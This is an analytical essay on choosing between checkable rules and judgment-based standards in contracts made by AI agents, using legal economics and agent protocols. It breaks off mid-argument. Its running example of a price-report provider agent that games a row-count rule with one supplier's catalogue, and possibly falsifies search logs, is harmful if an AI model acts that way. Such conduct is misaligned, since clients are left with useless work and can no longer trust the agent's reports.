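# Checkable rules and judgment-based standards in agreements between AI agents

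## What rules and standards are, and how AI agents make agreements

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or an organisation by searching, writing, calling other software and spending money. Two agents can make a deal when one needs something the other can supply. As in deals between people, the terms differ in how much they settle in advance. A term such as "Deliver by 18:00 on Friday", which lawyers call a rule, leaves only the actual time of delivery open to dispute. Lawyers call "Make a reasonable effort" a standard, and its meaning stays mostly open until somebody decides what effort would have been reasonable.

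Legislators and contract drafters have long had to choose between rules and standards. The usual economic treatment is *Rules versus Standards* (1992), in which the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared what each form costs to write, follow and apply. Another American legal scholar, Cass Sunstein, argued in *Problems with Rules* (1995) that rules often fit particular cases badly, and described the many forms between a rule and a standard. Agents that read and write ordinary language now face the same choice for every term they agree on.

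### When a term gets its content

Kaplow gives two traffic laws as an example. One forbids "driving in excess of 55 miles per hour", and the other forbids "driving at an excessive speed". Under the first law, the legislature has already decided how fast is too fast, so a court only has to find out how fast the car was going. Under the second, the court also has to decide, after the fact, whether that speed was excessive given the road, the traffic and the weather.

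Rules and standards therefore differ in when their content is decided. Whoever writes a rule decides its content before anyone acts, so only the facts need to be established afterwards. With a standard, someone decides after the act what the term required. An adjudicator is the third party, human or AI, that decides whether someone met a term. Rules also need adjudicators when the parties dispute the facts, but an adjudicator has much less to decide under a rule.

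Deciding whether someone has met a standard takes more than measurement. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, a 2026 paper on AI models and human legal judgments, uses the example of a grocery store that has to clean up a spill within a reasonable time. Measuring how long other stores take would help, but it would not settle the question, because "reasonable" refers to how stores ought to behave, and they may all be too slow.

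Whether a term is a rule or a standard depends on how much of its content people can know before they act, not on its wording alone, and the difference is a matter of degree. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives the example of a law against releasing hazardous substances into the water supply. The law is a rule if it lists the substances, and a standard if a court decides after the release whether the substance was hazardous. But if everyone knows that the court is likely to follow a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, the standard works almost like a rule, even though its wording is the same.

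### Detail is a separate matter

It is easy to picture rules as short and blunt, and standards as subtle. An example from 1983 shows why this is a mistake. Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, imagined a policymaker who must decide when airline pilots should stop flying. The aim is that a pilot retires once the expected cost of the accidents he might cause (their risk multiplied by their consequences) exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. Diver wrote three laws that might serve this aim:

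- No person may pilot a commercial airplane after his sixtieth birthday.
- No person may pilot a commercial airplane if his flying creates an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- No person may pilot a commercial airplane if he falls into a category set out in tables, which combine experience, hours flown, age, weight, blood pressure, eyesight and other variables.

The age limit and the tables are both rules because each fixes its whole content in advance, but the age limit contains one number and the tables contain many. The law on unreasonable risk is a standard, and it is about as short as the age limit. A standard also doesn't guarantee a subtle decision. Kaplow points out that nobody commissions extensive expert studies for a negligence case with modest stakes, and that the adjudicator may consider only a few of the factors that could matter. A tax code, which consists mostly of rules,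 draws finer distinctions than a jury would if asked what tax was appropriate.

The age limit was an American regulation from 1959 that stood until Congress raised the age to 65 in 2007. ACUS, the US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, called it "a model of precise policy articulation", but it gave the wrong result for many pilots. A rule is overinclusive when it prohibits conduct it should allow, and underinclusive when it allows conduct it should prohibit. The age limit was overinclusive because it grounded healthy pilots of 61, and underinclusive to the extent that it let dangerous pilots of 58 keep flying. Both errors arose because the regulation used age, which is easy to check from a pilot's papers, as a proxy for accident risk, which is not. A proxy is an observable fact that stands in for what the rulemaker cares about. The 55-mile limit uses speed as a proxy for danger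 in the same way.

Diver doubted that better drafting could remove the errors. He judged each law by whether people would agree on its meaning, how much effort it took to apply, and how well its results matched the policy, and he found that improving one of these tended to worsen another. For example, an exception for fit sixty-year-olds has to define fitness. "Reasonably healthy" is vague again, a weightlifting and running test measures the wrong thing, and a full medical definition leads back to the tables. One can instead start with the vague standard and tell the adjudicator of "unreasonable risk" to consider age, physical condition, alertness and skill, but this adds little if nobody knows how much each factor weighs.

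### A weekly report on supplier prices

Two agents making a small deal face the same choice. A client agent, acting for a company that buys supplies, pays a provider agent $200 for a weekly report on supplier prices. The agents could write the provider's duty as a rule that requires 500 rows, each with a source link, by 18:00 on Friday. Or they could write it as a standard that requires "reasonable effort to give an accurate picture of the market".

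Under the rule version, the client wants to know what suppliers charge, and the row count and links are proxies for that, since a long table with sources is usually a sign that somebody has looked. If the provider sends 430 rows, or sends the table on Saturday, it commits a breach, which is a failure to do what a term plainly requires. If it takes all 500 rows from one supplier's online catalogue, with a working link in each, it complies with the rule, but the client doesn't learn what other suppliers charge. This is evasion, or gaming, which means meeting the letter of a term while defeating its purpose. The rule is underinclusive because it allows such a table. It can also be overinclusive. If the whole market offers only 480 prices in a given week, a provider that finds all of them is still in breach.

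Under the standard version, the catalogue trick fails because one supplier's catalogue is not an accurate picture of a market with many suppliers. But the client and provider can still disagree about what the term requires. Suppose a large supplier's website was down on Thursday, and the provider tried it twice and then left the supplier out. The client calls this careless, and the provider calls it reasonable. A record of the week's events would not settle the dispute, because they already agree on what happened.

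### From the first offer to the payment

Proposals for agent commerce divide a deal in different ways. *AESP*, a 2026 economic protocol for agents, has eight states for negotiation alone, while *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) has ten stages from discovery to final settlement. The five essential steps are negotiation, acceptance, performance, checking and settlement.

The agents negotiate by exchanging offers, which *AESP* limits by default to ten rounds and 24 hours. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, a 2026 framework for verifiable negotiation, sends offers over A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents. Each offer must include a task number, a turn number, a deadline and, for each issue, the share that the sender proposes to take, between 0 and 1. An agent can bargain over the $200 in this form, but it cannot offer "an accurate picture of the market" unless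 somebody first turns accuracy into a number.

Acceptance turns an offer into obligations, but the word "accept" is not enough. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows a buyer who wants 100 units, a supplier who can commit to 90, and a carrier. An acceptance must identify the goods, the deadline, the conditions for accepting and paying for the goods, and the sender's authority to agree. In the paper's design, each company confirms the same version of the text by its hash, a short code computed from the content, and nobody owes anything until all have confirmed. The hash lets agents check that they accepted the same words, but not that they interpret a term like "reasonable effort" the same way.

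Circumstances may then change while the provider is carrying out the agreement. In the same procurement example, a road closure threatens the delivery date. The carrier can propose a new date, but the old one remains in force until every company that must consent to the change has confirmed the amended text. Otherwise the carrier and the buyer might work to different deadlines.

Checking compares the result with the terms. For a rule, this can be a check in the strict sense: a fixed procedure that a program runs on recorded facts to decide whether a party met the term. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a formal framework for agents that work under resource limits, writes success as a weighted sum:

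Σ wᵢ · 1[φᵢ] ≥ θ

Here each φᵢ is a condition, 1[φᵢ] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails, wᵢ is the condition's weight, and θ is the score the agent must reach. If "at least 500 rows" and "a link in every row" each have a weight of 0.5 and θ is 1, the provider must meet both conditions. The parties can also enter "reasonable effort" as a condition, but somebody then has to decide whether it holds, because the formula doesn't determine that.

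A program can easily mistake other signals for the result of a check. In A2A a task can have the status "completed", but Wang and colleagues stress that the end of a task does not establish that anyone fulfilled an obligation. For example, goods can arrive before anyone has inspected them. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan similarly observe that a payment can be valid even when the service it paid for is defective. This observation holds regardless of their product, though they have a reason to stress it because they work at a company, Evolutionairy AI, and are proposing a protocol to fill this gap.

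Settlement is the step that moves the money. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft specification for the Ethereum blockchain, describes one complete sequence. The client creates a job, agrees on a price with the provider, and pays that amount into escrow, where a neutral mechanism, here a program on the blockchain, holds it until the conditions for release are met. The provider submits a reference to its work. An evaluator, the adjudicator whom the client named when creating the job, then either marks the job as completed, which releases the money to the provider, or rejects it, which returns the money to the client. If the job expires without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund.

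This specification stores a job's budget as a number and its expiry as a timestamp, and the program acts on both. It stores the description of the work as a plain string of text, which the program never interprets. The two agents could write either the 500-row rule or the reasonable-effort standard into that string, and the program would treat them the same way, waiting for the evaluator in both cases.

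### What language models add

Programs made deals with each other long before language models existed. Algorithmic traders exchange prices and quantities, auction agents submit bids, and financial firms record stock options as data for computers to process. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that move money when their coded conditions hold. All of these depend on fixed fields. Adams Drafting's *Computable Contracts?* reproduces a scholarly abstract that limits such contracting to "a small subset of contracting scenarios", which are standardised ones where neither the law nor the facts are in much doubt. Parties who wanted vaguer terms could use a hybrid contract, which the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2021) describes as having some obligations in code and others in natural language, but people still had to interpret the natural-language part.

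A language model can work with "reasonable effort" directly. It can propose the phrase in a negotiation. When gathering prices, it can work out that an accurate picture probably needs the main suppliers and current figures. As an adjudicator, it can read a finished report and give an opinion on it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents in a simulated supply market called ContractSim, notes that agreements in ordinary language can include obligations that change over time, provisions for contingencies, and assurances about quality, as well as prices and quantities. Ordinary language also makes bargaining harder, because an agent has to estimate what an offer is worth by thinking through what would happen under the deal. In most earlier research on automated negotiation, each outcome came with a known value for each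 party.

Agents have already made real deals this way. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents built on the company's Claude models bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees. They negotiated in natural language, without a preset protocol, and made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total. One agent offered a free day with its owner's dog so that somebody could enjoy "some quality time", and another agent accepted. A conventional trading program would probably have had no field for that term. However, the stakes were low and the parties were colleagues who exchanged the goods in person, so the experiment is weak evidence of what happens when strangers disagree about the meaning of a phrase.

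How well models recover what a contract leaves unsaid is partly an empirical question. *Generative Gap Filling*, a 2026 law article, compares a contract to a radio signal with enough redundancy for a listener to rebuild the lost parts, and calls machines "superb receivers" of it. That assessment covers contracts written by humans and may not hold for contracts that agents write for each other. *The Generative Reasonable Person*, a 2025 law article, examines whether models can approximate the judgments of reasonableness that the law requires in cases of negligence, consent and contractual meaning.

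Since agents can now write either kind of term, someone has to choose between them, and can choose separately for each part of a deal. The deadline for the price report might be a rule and its accuracy a standard. Who decides when the agents disagree can matter more than how the term is worded. Crapis and colleagues allow the client to name itself as evaluator, so a provider that accepts "reasonable effort" on those conditions lets its customer decide, after the work is done, whether the effort was reasonable.

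## When it pays to fix a term in advance

Writing a rule takes work before anyone acts. For the weekly price report, someone has to decide which suppliers the table must cover, how old a price may be, and how often to retry a website that is down. Writing "reasonable effort" instead postpones those decisions, and many may never need to be settled, because most deals end without a dispute. But the provider later has to work out what the phrase requires, and an adjudicator has to work it out again if the client complains. Rules usually take more work to create, while standards usually take more work to interpret and apply, a trade-off that Kaplow made central to the economic analysis.

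An appendix to the 1992 article puts the trade-off into algebra. It considers a legislature that wants to keep the total cost of a law low, whoever bears it. The same algebra fits a contract template that many pairs of agents reuse, with the template's author in the legislature's place. It needs five quantities:

- k is the extra cost of writing the term as a rule, which the author pays once.
- c is the extra cost to an actor of finding out what a standard requires, compared with reading a rule.
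- e is the extra cost of adjudicating one dispute under a standard.
- n is the number of actors or, for a template, the number of deals that reuse it.
- p is the chance that an act leads to enforcement or, for a template, that a deal ends in a dispute.

k, c and e are differences between the two forms, so a cost that is the same under both, such as an evaluator's basic fee, cancels out.

### What the actors know before they act

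The value of fixing a term in advance depends on whether actors find out what it requires, and they often have no reason to. *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* (Posner, 1997), a short restatement and critique of the model by an American law professor, describes actors as weighing the price of legal advice against what the advice would save them.

Suppose first that nobody finds out, under either form. The provider gathers prices in its usual way and hopes for the best. A rule then has no effect on conduct, and its only benefit is that disputes cost less to decide. With n deals there are np disputes on average, and each one costs e more under a standard. A rule therefore costs more overall if

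k > npe

As Posner explains, a legislature that expects few accidents and has efficient courts should not pay for research into harms that may never occur.

If every actor finds out under both forms, conduct is again the same, because the model gives the rule and the standard the same content. But now each of the n actors also spends c on working out the standard, so a rule costs more only if

k > nc + npe

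Actors may also read a rule but not investigate a standard. Posner finds this plausible, since a lawyer can look up a rule in the legislative code but has to study a body of cases to predict how a court will apply a standard. Here the two forms lead to different conduct. Under the rule, actors take the precautions that the law calls for, and under the standard they guess. Let g be the average gain per deal from this better conduct, after subtracting what it costs to read the rule. A rule then costs more if

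k > ng + npe

Better conduct may also change how many disputes arise, which this formula leaves out.

The size of g can be estimated roughly. Let V be what an actor gains by knowing the content of the term, and r the cost of reading it as a rule. The actor reads the rule because V is greater than r, but doesn't work out what the standard requires because V is less than r + c. If the actor bears all the consequences of its conduct, g equals V − r, which lies between 0 and c. When somebody else bears the consequences, g can be larger. For example, a provider may lose little from a bad price report while its client orders from the wrong supplier for a month.

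This situation is also the basis for Kaplow's claim that a rule can guide conduct better even where an adjudicator would judge more accurately under a standard. An accurate verdict improves conduct only if the actor could foresee it. In the earlier example, a large supplier's website was down on Thursday. A week later, an expert evaluator might rightly conclude that the provider should have telephoned because this supplier has a third of the market. On Thursday the provider didn't know that, and spending $5 to find out made little sense on a $200 job. A rule requiring the provider to retry every listed supplier four times over two days is cruder, because it wastes effort on small suppliers and doesn't cover telephoning. But the provider can read it at once and follow it, and the client probably gets a better report. The advantage shrinks if the provider can cheaply predict the expert's verdict.

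### How many deals a rule needs

For actors who find out what the term requires under both forms, a rule saves c + pe on each deal, so it breaks even when n reaches

k / (c + pe)

Suppose, using invented but not absurd figures, that replacing the phrase "reasonable effort to give an accurate picture of the market" with a rule that lists every requirement costs $400 more in drafting. With the phrase, a provider spends $0.50 more per deal on interpretation than with the rule, 2% of deals end in a dispute, and each dispute costs $20 more to decide. The rule then saves $0.50 + 0.02 × $20 = $0.90 a deal and pays for itself after about 445 deals. If providers never look into the term in either form, the rule saves $0.40 a deal and breaks even at 1,000 deals. If they read rules but don't investigate standards, break-even falls between those two numbers, provided that they bear the consequences of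 their own conduct. Posner notes that a real population will contain people of all three kinds. For a mixed population of agents who bear those consequences, the rule would also break even between 445 and 1,000 deals.

How often a term is used therefore matters. A client and a provider that make a deal for one report each week make 52 deals a year and would need more than eight years to recover $400. A marketplace that hosts a thousand such deals a week would recover it within days. So a marketplace operator can have good reason to write a rule for a term that any single pair of its users should leave vague.

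Only deals for which the same content is suitable count towards n. If a marketplace has 5,000 deals spread evenly over 50 kinds of goods, and each kind needs its own list of suppliers and its own limit on the age of prices, the author has to write 50 rules for 100 deals each. At $400 a rule, none of them would recover its cost. Deals made after a rule goes out of date don't count either, so a list of suppliers that needs a full rewrite every January has to recover its cost within the year.

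### When one decision settles the next

The comparison so far assumes that each adjudicator starts afresh. In many legal systems, a court's decision binds or at least guides later courts, and Kaplow shows that this changes the comparison. Once a court has decided that 70 miles per hour on a clear motorway is excessive, later drivers can read the decision and later courts can apply it. The court, rather than the legislature, has turned the standard into a rule on that point.

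With precedent, the extra costs of a standard stop after the first decision. If each deal has the same independent chance p of a dispute, the first dispute arrives after 1/p deals on average, which is 50 deals at 2%. When n is large enough to make at least one dispute nearly certain, the total extra cost of the standard is about

- e if actors never find out what the term requires,
- c/p + e if they find out under both forms,
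- g/p + e if they would find out only under a rule.

With the earlier figures, and g at $0.20, these come to $20, $45 and $30. All stay far below the rule's $400 cost however often agents reuse the template, so on these assumptions a rule never pays.

That result is unrealistic in most settings, because it assumes that a $20 decision can replace $400 of drafting. Deciding whether one provider should have retried one website doesn't settle how providers should handle stale prices or missing suppliers. Suppose instead that the first evaluator spends an extra $400 to do all the drafter's research. If agents find out what the term requires under both forms, the rule then pays after about 140 deals, because the standard requires the same research and providers also spend money interpreting it before the decision. If agents never find out, the standard still costs slightly less on average, because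 a dispute may never arise, and then nobody has to do the research.

Precedent also helps less when disputes are rare. If only one deal in a thousand leads to a dispute, providers make a thousand deals on average before getting an answer, and spend about $500 on interpretation in the meantime. Even if the decision costs $20 and settles everything, the rule pays off after about 1,470 deals.

For agents, this depends on whether later agents can find an earlier decision and whether later evaluators follow it. A client's private ruling on one report sets no precedent for anyone else. Plans for some agent protocols include shared collections of decisions for this purpose.

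### What cheaper AI changes

A language model can lower k by drafting, c by predicting how an adjudicator would read a phrase, and e by doing the adjudication. Suppose that AI first cuts c to $0.05 and e to $1.50, and that later k falls too, to $20. With disputes still at 2%, the break-even points are:

| Costs | Saving per deal if agents are informed | Break-even if agents are informed | Break-even if agents stay uninformed |
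|---|---|---|---|
| k = $400, c = $0.50, e = $20 | $0.90 | 445 deals | 1,000 deals |
| k = $400, c = $0.05, e = $1.50 | $0.08 | 5,000 deals | 13,334 deals |
| k = $20, c = $0.05, e = $1.50 | $0.08 | 250 deals | 667 deals |

Cheaper interpretation and adjudication make standards attractive for all but the most common deals, while cheaper drafting makes rules attractive for less common deals too. Cheap AI by itself favours neither form, because only the ratio of drafting costs to the other two matters. If all three costs fell tenfold, the break-even point would stay at 445.

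Legal scholars who expect AI to favour one form have usually focused on one of these costs. Casey and Niblett, in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that machines will translate a lawmaker's goals into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios". They call such a command a micro-directive and present it as a new form of law with the benefits of both rules and standards. In the model, this is mostly a fall in k, because a fine-grained rule becomes almost free to write. The Law & Liberty essay *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by looking at c. It argues that better legal search and prediction make standards less uncertain, and so remove much of their disadvantage. Abramowicz (2025), in *Law's Cost Disease*, focuses on the cost of litigation. If that cost drops far enough, lawmakers could relax bright-line rules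 and rely more on standards. These predictions are compatible, and which of them comes true depends on which cost falls fastest.

It is hard to say whether agents will find it cheaper to fix a term in advance or interpret it later. A model can draft forty conditions for a price report in a minute, which suggests a very low k. But k is the cost of a rule with the right content, and somebody may still have to find out whether those forty conditions describe an accurate report. The cost of interpretation may also fall further than the table suggests, because a company can run hundreds of copies of one provider agent and let them share notes. The company then pays to interpret a phrase once, not once per deal.

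Predictions have to be accurate as well as easy to make, and the experiments in *Generative Gap Filling* give some idea of how accurate they might be. Arbel and Hoffman hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked language models and experienced lawyers to work out what it said. The models recovered the term 88% of the time and the lawyers 59%, but the models managed only about 60% where the parties had chosen something unusual. Agents that make a common kind of agreement in standard language can probably learn with little effort what a gap in it means. Agents that want unusual terms should expect more mistakes, and for them c should include the losses from those mistakes.

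The adjudication cost e may not fall as far as the price of computing. The slides *YLS AI policy and the legal system* (2026) list obstacles to cheaper legal services, two of which could also affect agents. One is "adversarial dynamics", in which lawyers become more productive without better outcomes. If each agent answers the other's ten pages of argument with a hundred, the evaluator has more to read. The other is that human involvement limits the gains to human speed, so if the evaluator is a person, the dispute still takes as long as that person needs to decide it.

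The table also holds the dispute rate, p, at 2%, which is doubtful. Abramowicz expects cheaper litigation to let more plaintiffs defend their rights and to bring more cases to trial. According to *Hyperlaw*, an AI Frontiers article on how AI will change the way law develops, more complete contracts could make litigation rarer, but AI could also make it more frequent. A client that can contest a report for $1.50 may contest many more reports. If the dispute rate in the table's second row rose from 2% to 20%, a rule would save $0.35 a deal and break even at about 1,140 deals instead of 5,000.

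### Where the figures come from

Applying any of these results requires numbers, and Posner's main objection is that lawmakers don't have them. A legislature would have to know the cost of writing the rule, the cost of enforcing the standard, the price of legal advice, and how likely accidents are with and without that advice. A study thorough enough to supply all these figures would also reveal the best content for the rule, so the legislature might as well enact that rule. A narrower study, which only determined whether to use a rule, might not be worth its price, and finding out would take another study, and so on without end. Posner adds that real courts and legislatures mostly imitate earlier laws and decisions instead of doing what the model recommends.

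Posner doesn't think this defeats economic models in general, since they can draw attention to factors nobody can measure precisely. The objection is also weaker for a busy agent marketplace than for a legislature. The operator can count deals and disputes, and knows what its evaluators charge. The effort of interpretation is harder to observe, though the operator could sample how much computing agents use on a clause. A sensible operator might start with a standard, record the disputes, and write a rule once enough of them depend on the same question. Posner says courts do something similar, deriving a rule when earlier cases on similar facts agree and falling back on a standard when the cases are few or inconsistent.

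The objection holds for two agents with a single $200 deal. Any serious estimate of the five quantities would cost more than the choice could save, so they do better to copy a template that others have used without trouble. Posner's point about thorough studies also applies to them in a milder form. An agent that has worked out whether a full rule for the price report would be worthwhile has probably already drafted most of the rule.

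### What changes when agents look after themselves

Kaplow's comparison assumes that the rule and the standard have the same content, that adjudicators are unbiased, and that nobody evades the term. These assumptions are reasonable for isolating the effect of timing, but all three are doubtful when each agent acts for a principal who wants the better deal.

The assumption that the rule and the standard have equal content fails first. "At least 500 rows with a source link" does not require the same thing as "an accurate picture of the market". A rule that did would cost much more to write, so a drafter who uses the short rule's price as k in the formula is comparing two different duties. Sometimes no drafter could write the equivalent rule at any price. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser observe in their work on regulation that an efficient rule has to balance harm against each actor's cost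 of compliance, and that those costs are often private information. Only the provider knows what it would cost to find the last fifty rows, and it has a reason to overstate the cost.

Evasion can outweigh everything else in the formula. Suppose a report copied from a single supplier's catalogue is worthless to the client, who loses the full $200. If that happens in just one deal in 220, the average loss is about $0.90 a deal, which cancels the saving from the rule. With the lower AI costs, one deal in 2,500 is enough to cancel it. Cheaper adjudication doesn't reduce the harm from evasion, so as adjudication costs fall, the choice depends more on how often a provider can comply with a rule's wording and still deliver something useless.

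The risk of a biased adjudicator, by contrast, favours a rule, because a standard leaves more for the adjudicator to decide. In a simulated choice-of-law case in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT followed the law every time under both a rule and a standard. Human judges did so more often under the rule, though the difference was not statistically significant. The GPT result is encouraging, but GPT had no money at stake, so the case didn't test for bias from self-interest. The draft Ethereum specification for escrowed jobs, however, lets a client act as its own evaluator. A provider that expects such a client to reject one good report in twenty would have to charge about $210.50 to collect $200 on average. Much of the extra $10.50 is a transfer between the parties, which a legislature minimising total cost could ignore, but it matters to the provider, who may refuse a deal that would have benefited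 both.

A standard can also lead people to do more than it requires, a waste that the simple model leaves out. Posner argues that people often look for technicalities in rules but overcomply with standards, because they try to show the qualities they think a court will look for. His example, borrowed from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, is the Soviet campaign against Western motorcycle helmets. No law banned the helmets, but riders began wearing them only at night to avoid seeming disloyal. Similarly, a provider held to "reasonable effort" might query every website thirty times and attach a long log of its searches. The client would then pay more for the report without learning anything more about what suppliers charge.

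Finally, agents with separate owners don't minimise their combined costs. The author of a rule pays the drafting cost k before the first deal, while the savings on interpretation and disputes come later and go partly to the other side, or to strangers who copy the template. A client that spends $400 on a careful rule and then buys only ten reports has paid for something that mostly benefits others. Unless a marketplace or trade association pays for the drafting, agents may keep using vague terms long after a rule would have lowered their combined costs.

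## Why contracting parties leave some terms vague

Lack of money for drafting can't fully explain vague contract terms, because companies that can afford careful lawyers often use them too. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, searched a database of 24,965 contracts and found "best efforts" terms in 17% of them and "reasonable" terms in 53%.

Unlike a lawmaker, two parties who draft their own contract know the business it covers, share the gains from better terms, and can often choose the adjudicator and some of the procedure as well as the wording. Scott and Triantis call the costs of planning, bargaining and drafting "front-end costs", and the costs of later proving and deciding a dispute "back-end costs".

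### Who picks the proxies

A court doesn't observe performance directly, so even if a contract requires a widget exactly 0.0025 inches wide, the judge hears witnesses argue about the width. If the contract is for a ten-pound widget, the parties have already chosen weight as the proxy, and the court only has to decide whose evidence about the weight to believe. If the contract is for a widget "of merchantable quality", the court must also decide how much weight matters compared with everything else about the widget. Scott and Triantis distinguish precise terms, for which the parties pick the proxies in advance, from vague terms, which leave the court to pick them with hindsight.

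In *Bloor v. Falstaff* (1978), Falstaff Brewing had bought most of the distribution network of another brewer, Ballantine, and for six years owed a royalty of $0.50 on every barrel sold. Because the royalty made each extra barrel less profitable, the contract also required Falstaff to use its "best efforts" to keep sales high. When the seller sued, the judge compared Ballantine's sales with those of Rheingold and Schaefer, two brewers of similar size that distributed their own beer and so had no such reason to limit sales. The parties could have written a benchmark like this into the contract, as many franchise agreements do by requiring sales comparable to those of similar outlets.

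Picking the proxy early is also risky because it can stop tracking what it was chosen to measure. In *Eastern Air Lines v. Gulf Oil* (1975), the parties had tied the price of jet fuel to a crude oil price listed in a trade publication. Government regulation after the oil crisis stopped the listed price from following the market, and the court declined to choose a substitute. Scott and Triantis suggest that the parties could have invited the court to choose one by adding the words "any other appropriate index".

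A court can apply a vague term with hindsight, but its verdict guides the performing party's conduct only if that party can foresee it. A provider that has to buy a year of price data in January can't be guided by a verdict that depends on what the market did in June.

Uncertainty about which proxy an adjudicator will use can also discourage gaming. A provider paid for 500 rows can concentrate on the row count. If an adjudicator might check the row count, the spread of suppliers or the age of the prices, a thorough search improves the provider's chances on all three. Scott and Triantis give an example from baseball. Clubs seldom pay players per home run, because a player might then try for one when the team needs something else. Bonuses for being voted Most Valuable Player are more common. Uncertainty helps only if every proxy the adjudicator might choose correlates with good work, and it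 helps less if the provider can easily predict the choice.

### Who has to prove the breach

An adjudicator doesn't need to be very accurate for a vague term to work. Scott and Triantis describe a seller who can finish a widget with an ordinary veneer or, for $200 more, a premium one. The contract requires the premium veneer and sets damages at $400. Suppose a court would find a breach 75% of the time if the veneer was ordinary, and 20% of the time if it was premium. Using the ordinary veneer saves $200 but adds $220 in expected damages, so the seller does what it promised. More generally, and leaving aside the cost of the lawsuit, a term deters breach if

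D(q₁ − q₀) > s

Here D is the damages, q₁ is the chance that the adjudicator finds a breach when there was one, q₀ is the chance that it finds one when there was none, and s is what the provider saves by breaching.

The parties can change these chances by agreeing on a standard of proof, which is how sure the adjudicator must be before finding a breach. Civil courts usually ask only whether a breach is more likely than not. A stricter standard protects honest providers but lets off more careless ones. If the stricter standard lowered q₁ from 75% to 50% and q₀ only from 20% to 10%, the expected penalty for using the ordinary veneer would fall to $160, and the seller would save money by breaching.

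The parties can also agree on who carries the burden of proof, and so who loses if the evidence is too weak. In an example from Scott and Triantis, a task costs the provider $100 to perform, damages for not performing are $105, and proving performance costs $10. If the client carries the burden, it has no reason to sue a provider that has performed, so the provider is $5 better off performing. If the provider carries the burden, it must also spend $10 to prove that it performed, so it is $5 worse off performing than breaching.

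The best place to put the burden of proof can change when the provider holds the records. If showing its search log costs an AI agent one cent, carrying the burden hardly reduces its reward for performing, while the client would struggle to prove that a search never took place. A missing log then suggests that the provider didn't do the search, because it would otherwise have produced the log. But the party with the best access to the records is often also the one that can falsify them most easily. Scott and Triantis offer no general rule for placing the burden and expect parties to fit it to their own deal. Some parties already do this. One employment agreement, for example, requires the company to prove any breach of a particular section by its executive.

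Scott and Triantis conclude that when parties make enforcement cheaper in these ways, they should use more vague terms.

### When an expensive lawsuit is useful

The vague terms in takeover agreements are hard to explain as a way of saving on drafting costs. Months can pass between signing and closing, and a "material adverse change" clause lets the buyer walk away if the target company's business deteriorates badly in between. Pfizer's 2009 agreement to buy Wyeth for about $68 billion had such a clause, but it set no numerical threshold for the deterioration. Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, point out that a threshold for revenue, earnings or share price would be easy to draft and cheap to verify. The buyers of Goodman Global, for instance, could insist on earnings of at least $255 million for 2007. Lawyers predicted a general move to more precise clauses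 after the attacks of September 2001 and again after the credit crisis, but this largely didn't happen.

Parties may leave terms vague because their lawyers fear blame for unusual wording, because advisers who are paid only if the deal is signed like wording that hides a disagreement, or because a party that proposes detailed exit conditions may seem to expect trouble. Choi and Triantis accept that these reasons could play a part but doubt that they fully explain the vagueness. Takeover agreements often state exactly what the buyer must pay to leave, so the parties are evidently willing to discuss failure.

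One explanation is that the cost of a lawsuit can be useful. A numerical test is easy to check but often mismeasures what the parties care about. In an acquisition, for example, the target's share price may fall because the whole market fell, or hold up for a while as its managers neglect the business. Whichever side benefits from the result can insist on it at no cost. Under a vague clause, a seller whose buyer walks away has to pay for a lawsuit before learning the verdict. The seller usually knows whether its business has deteriorated, so this cost can discourage it from suing when the buyer had good reason to leave.

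Suppose that winning is worth $100 million to the seller and that the court decides correctly 70% of the time. Before legal costs, a seller with a sound business expects to gain $70 million from suing, and a seller whose business has deteriorated expects $30 million. If the lawsuit costs $50 million, only the seller with the sound business sues. The cost of suing thus screens out bad claims even though the court sometimes errs. This gives the seller more reason to look after the business before closing, and a buyer that knows a lawsuit is coming has more reason to settle.

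In this example the screen works if the lawsuit costs between 30% and 70% of what is at stake. If it costs less, both kinds of seller sue, and if it costs more, neither does. The parties can change this percentage by setting a break-up fee, which changes the stakes, or by choosing arbitration, which changes the cost. So vagueness could be a sensible strategy, but the example isn't evidence that merger lawyers have it in mind, and Choi and Triantis don't compare it with other solutions.

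Triantis co-wrote both articles, but they give AI agents nearly opposite advice about the cost of disputes. If an AI adjudicator charges $1.50 to decide whether a client gets back $200 for a price report, the cost no longer screens out any complaints. If the adjudicator is right 70% of the time, a client with a good report can expect $60 from complaining. A marketplace could restore the screening with a non-refundable filing fee between $60 and $140. A deposit that the client forfeits only if the complaint fails would work over a wider range, from about $86 to $466, and most clients with a real complaint would get it back. If the adjudicator were right 95% of the time, a deposit of only $11 would deter a client with a good report.

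### Why even cheap drafting leaves gaps

Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025) ask in *Contractibility Design* how precise a contract should be when precision costs money. In their model, a buyer who doesn't know the contractor's costs offers a menu of promised actions, each with a payment. In the price report, the action could be coverage, the share of the market's suppliers that the report includes.

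The client also chooses an evidence structure, which specifies the set E(x) of evidence that each possible action x produces. If the provider promised y but did x, the client can prove a breach only if x produces some piece of evidence that y could not have produced. Otherwise the provider counts as having kept its promise. For example, if the evidence shows only whether coverage reached 50%, a provider that promised 80% will deliver 50%, because extra coverage costs money and it collects its full payment either way.

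Each pair of actions that the evidence can tell apart adds to the cost. If D(x) is the set of actions that the evidence can distinguish from x, the two kinds of cost are

front-end cost = ∫ ∫_D(x) g_f(x, z) dz dx

back-end cost = ∫ ∫_D(x) g_b(x, z) dz dQ(x)

where g_f and g_b are the costs of telling z apart from x, before and after the provider acts. The front-end cost covers every distinction in the contract, whether or not it ever matters. The back-end cost is weighted by Q, the distribution of what providers actually do.

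Corrao and colleagues prove that any positive front-end cost, however small, makes it best to specify only finitely many levels. To see why, take two neighbouring levels of coverage separated by a gap of width t, and add a level halfway between them:

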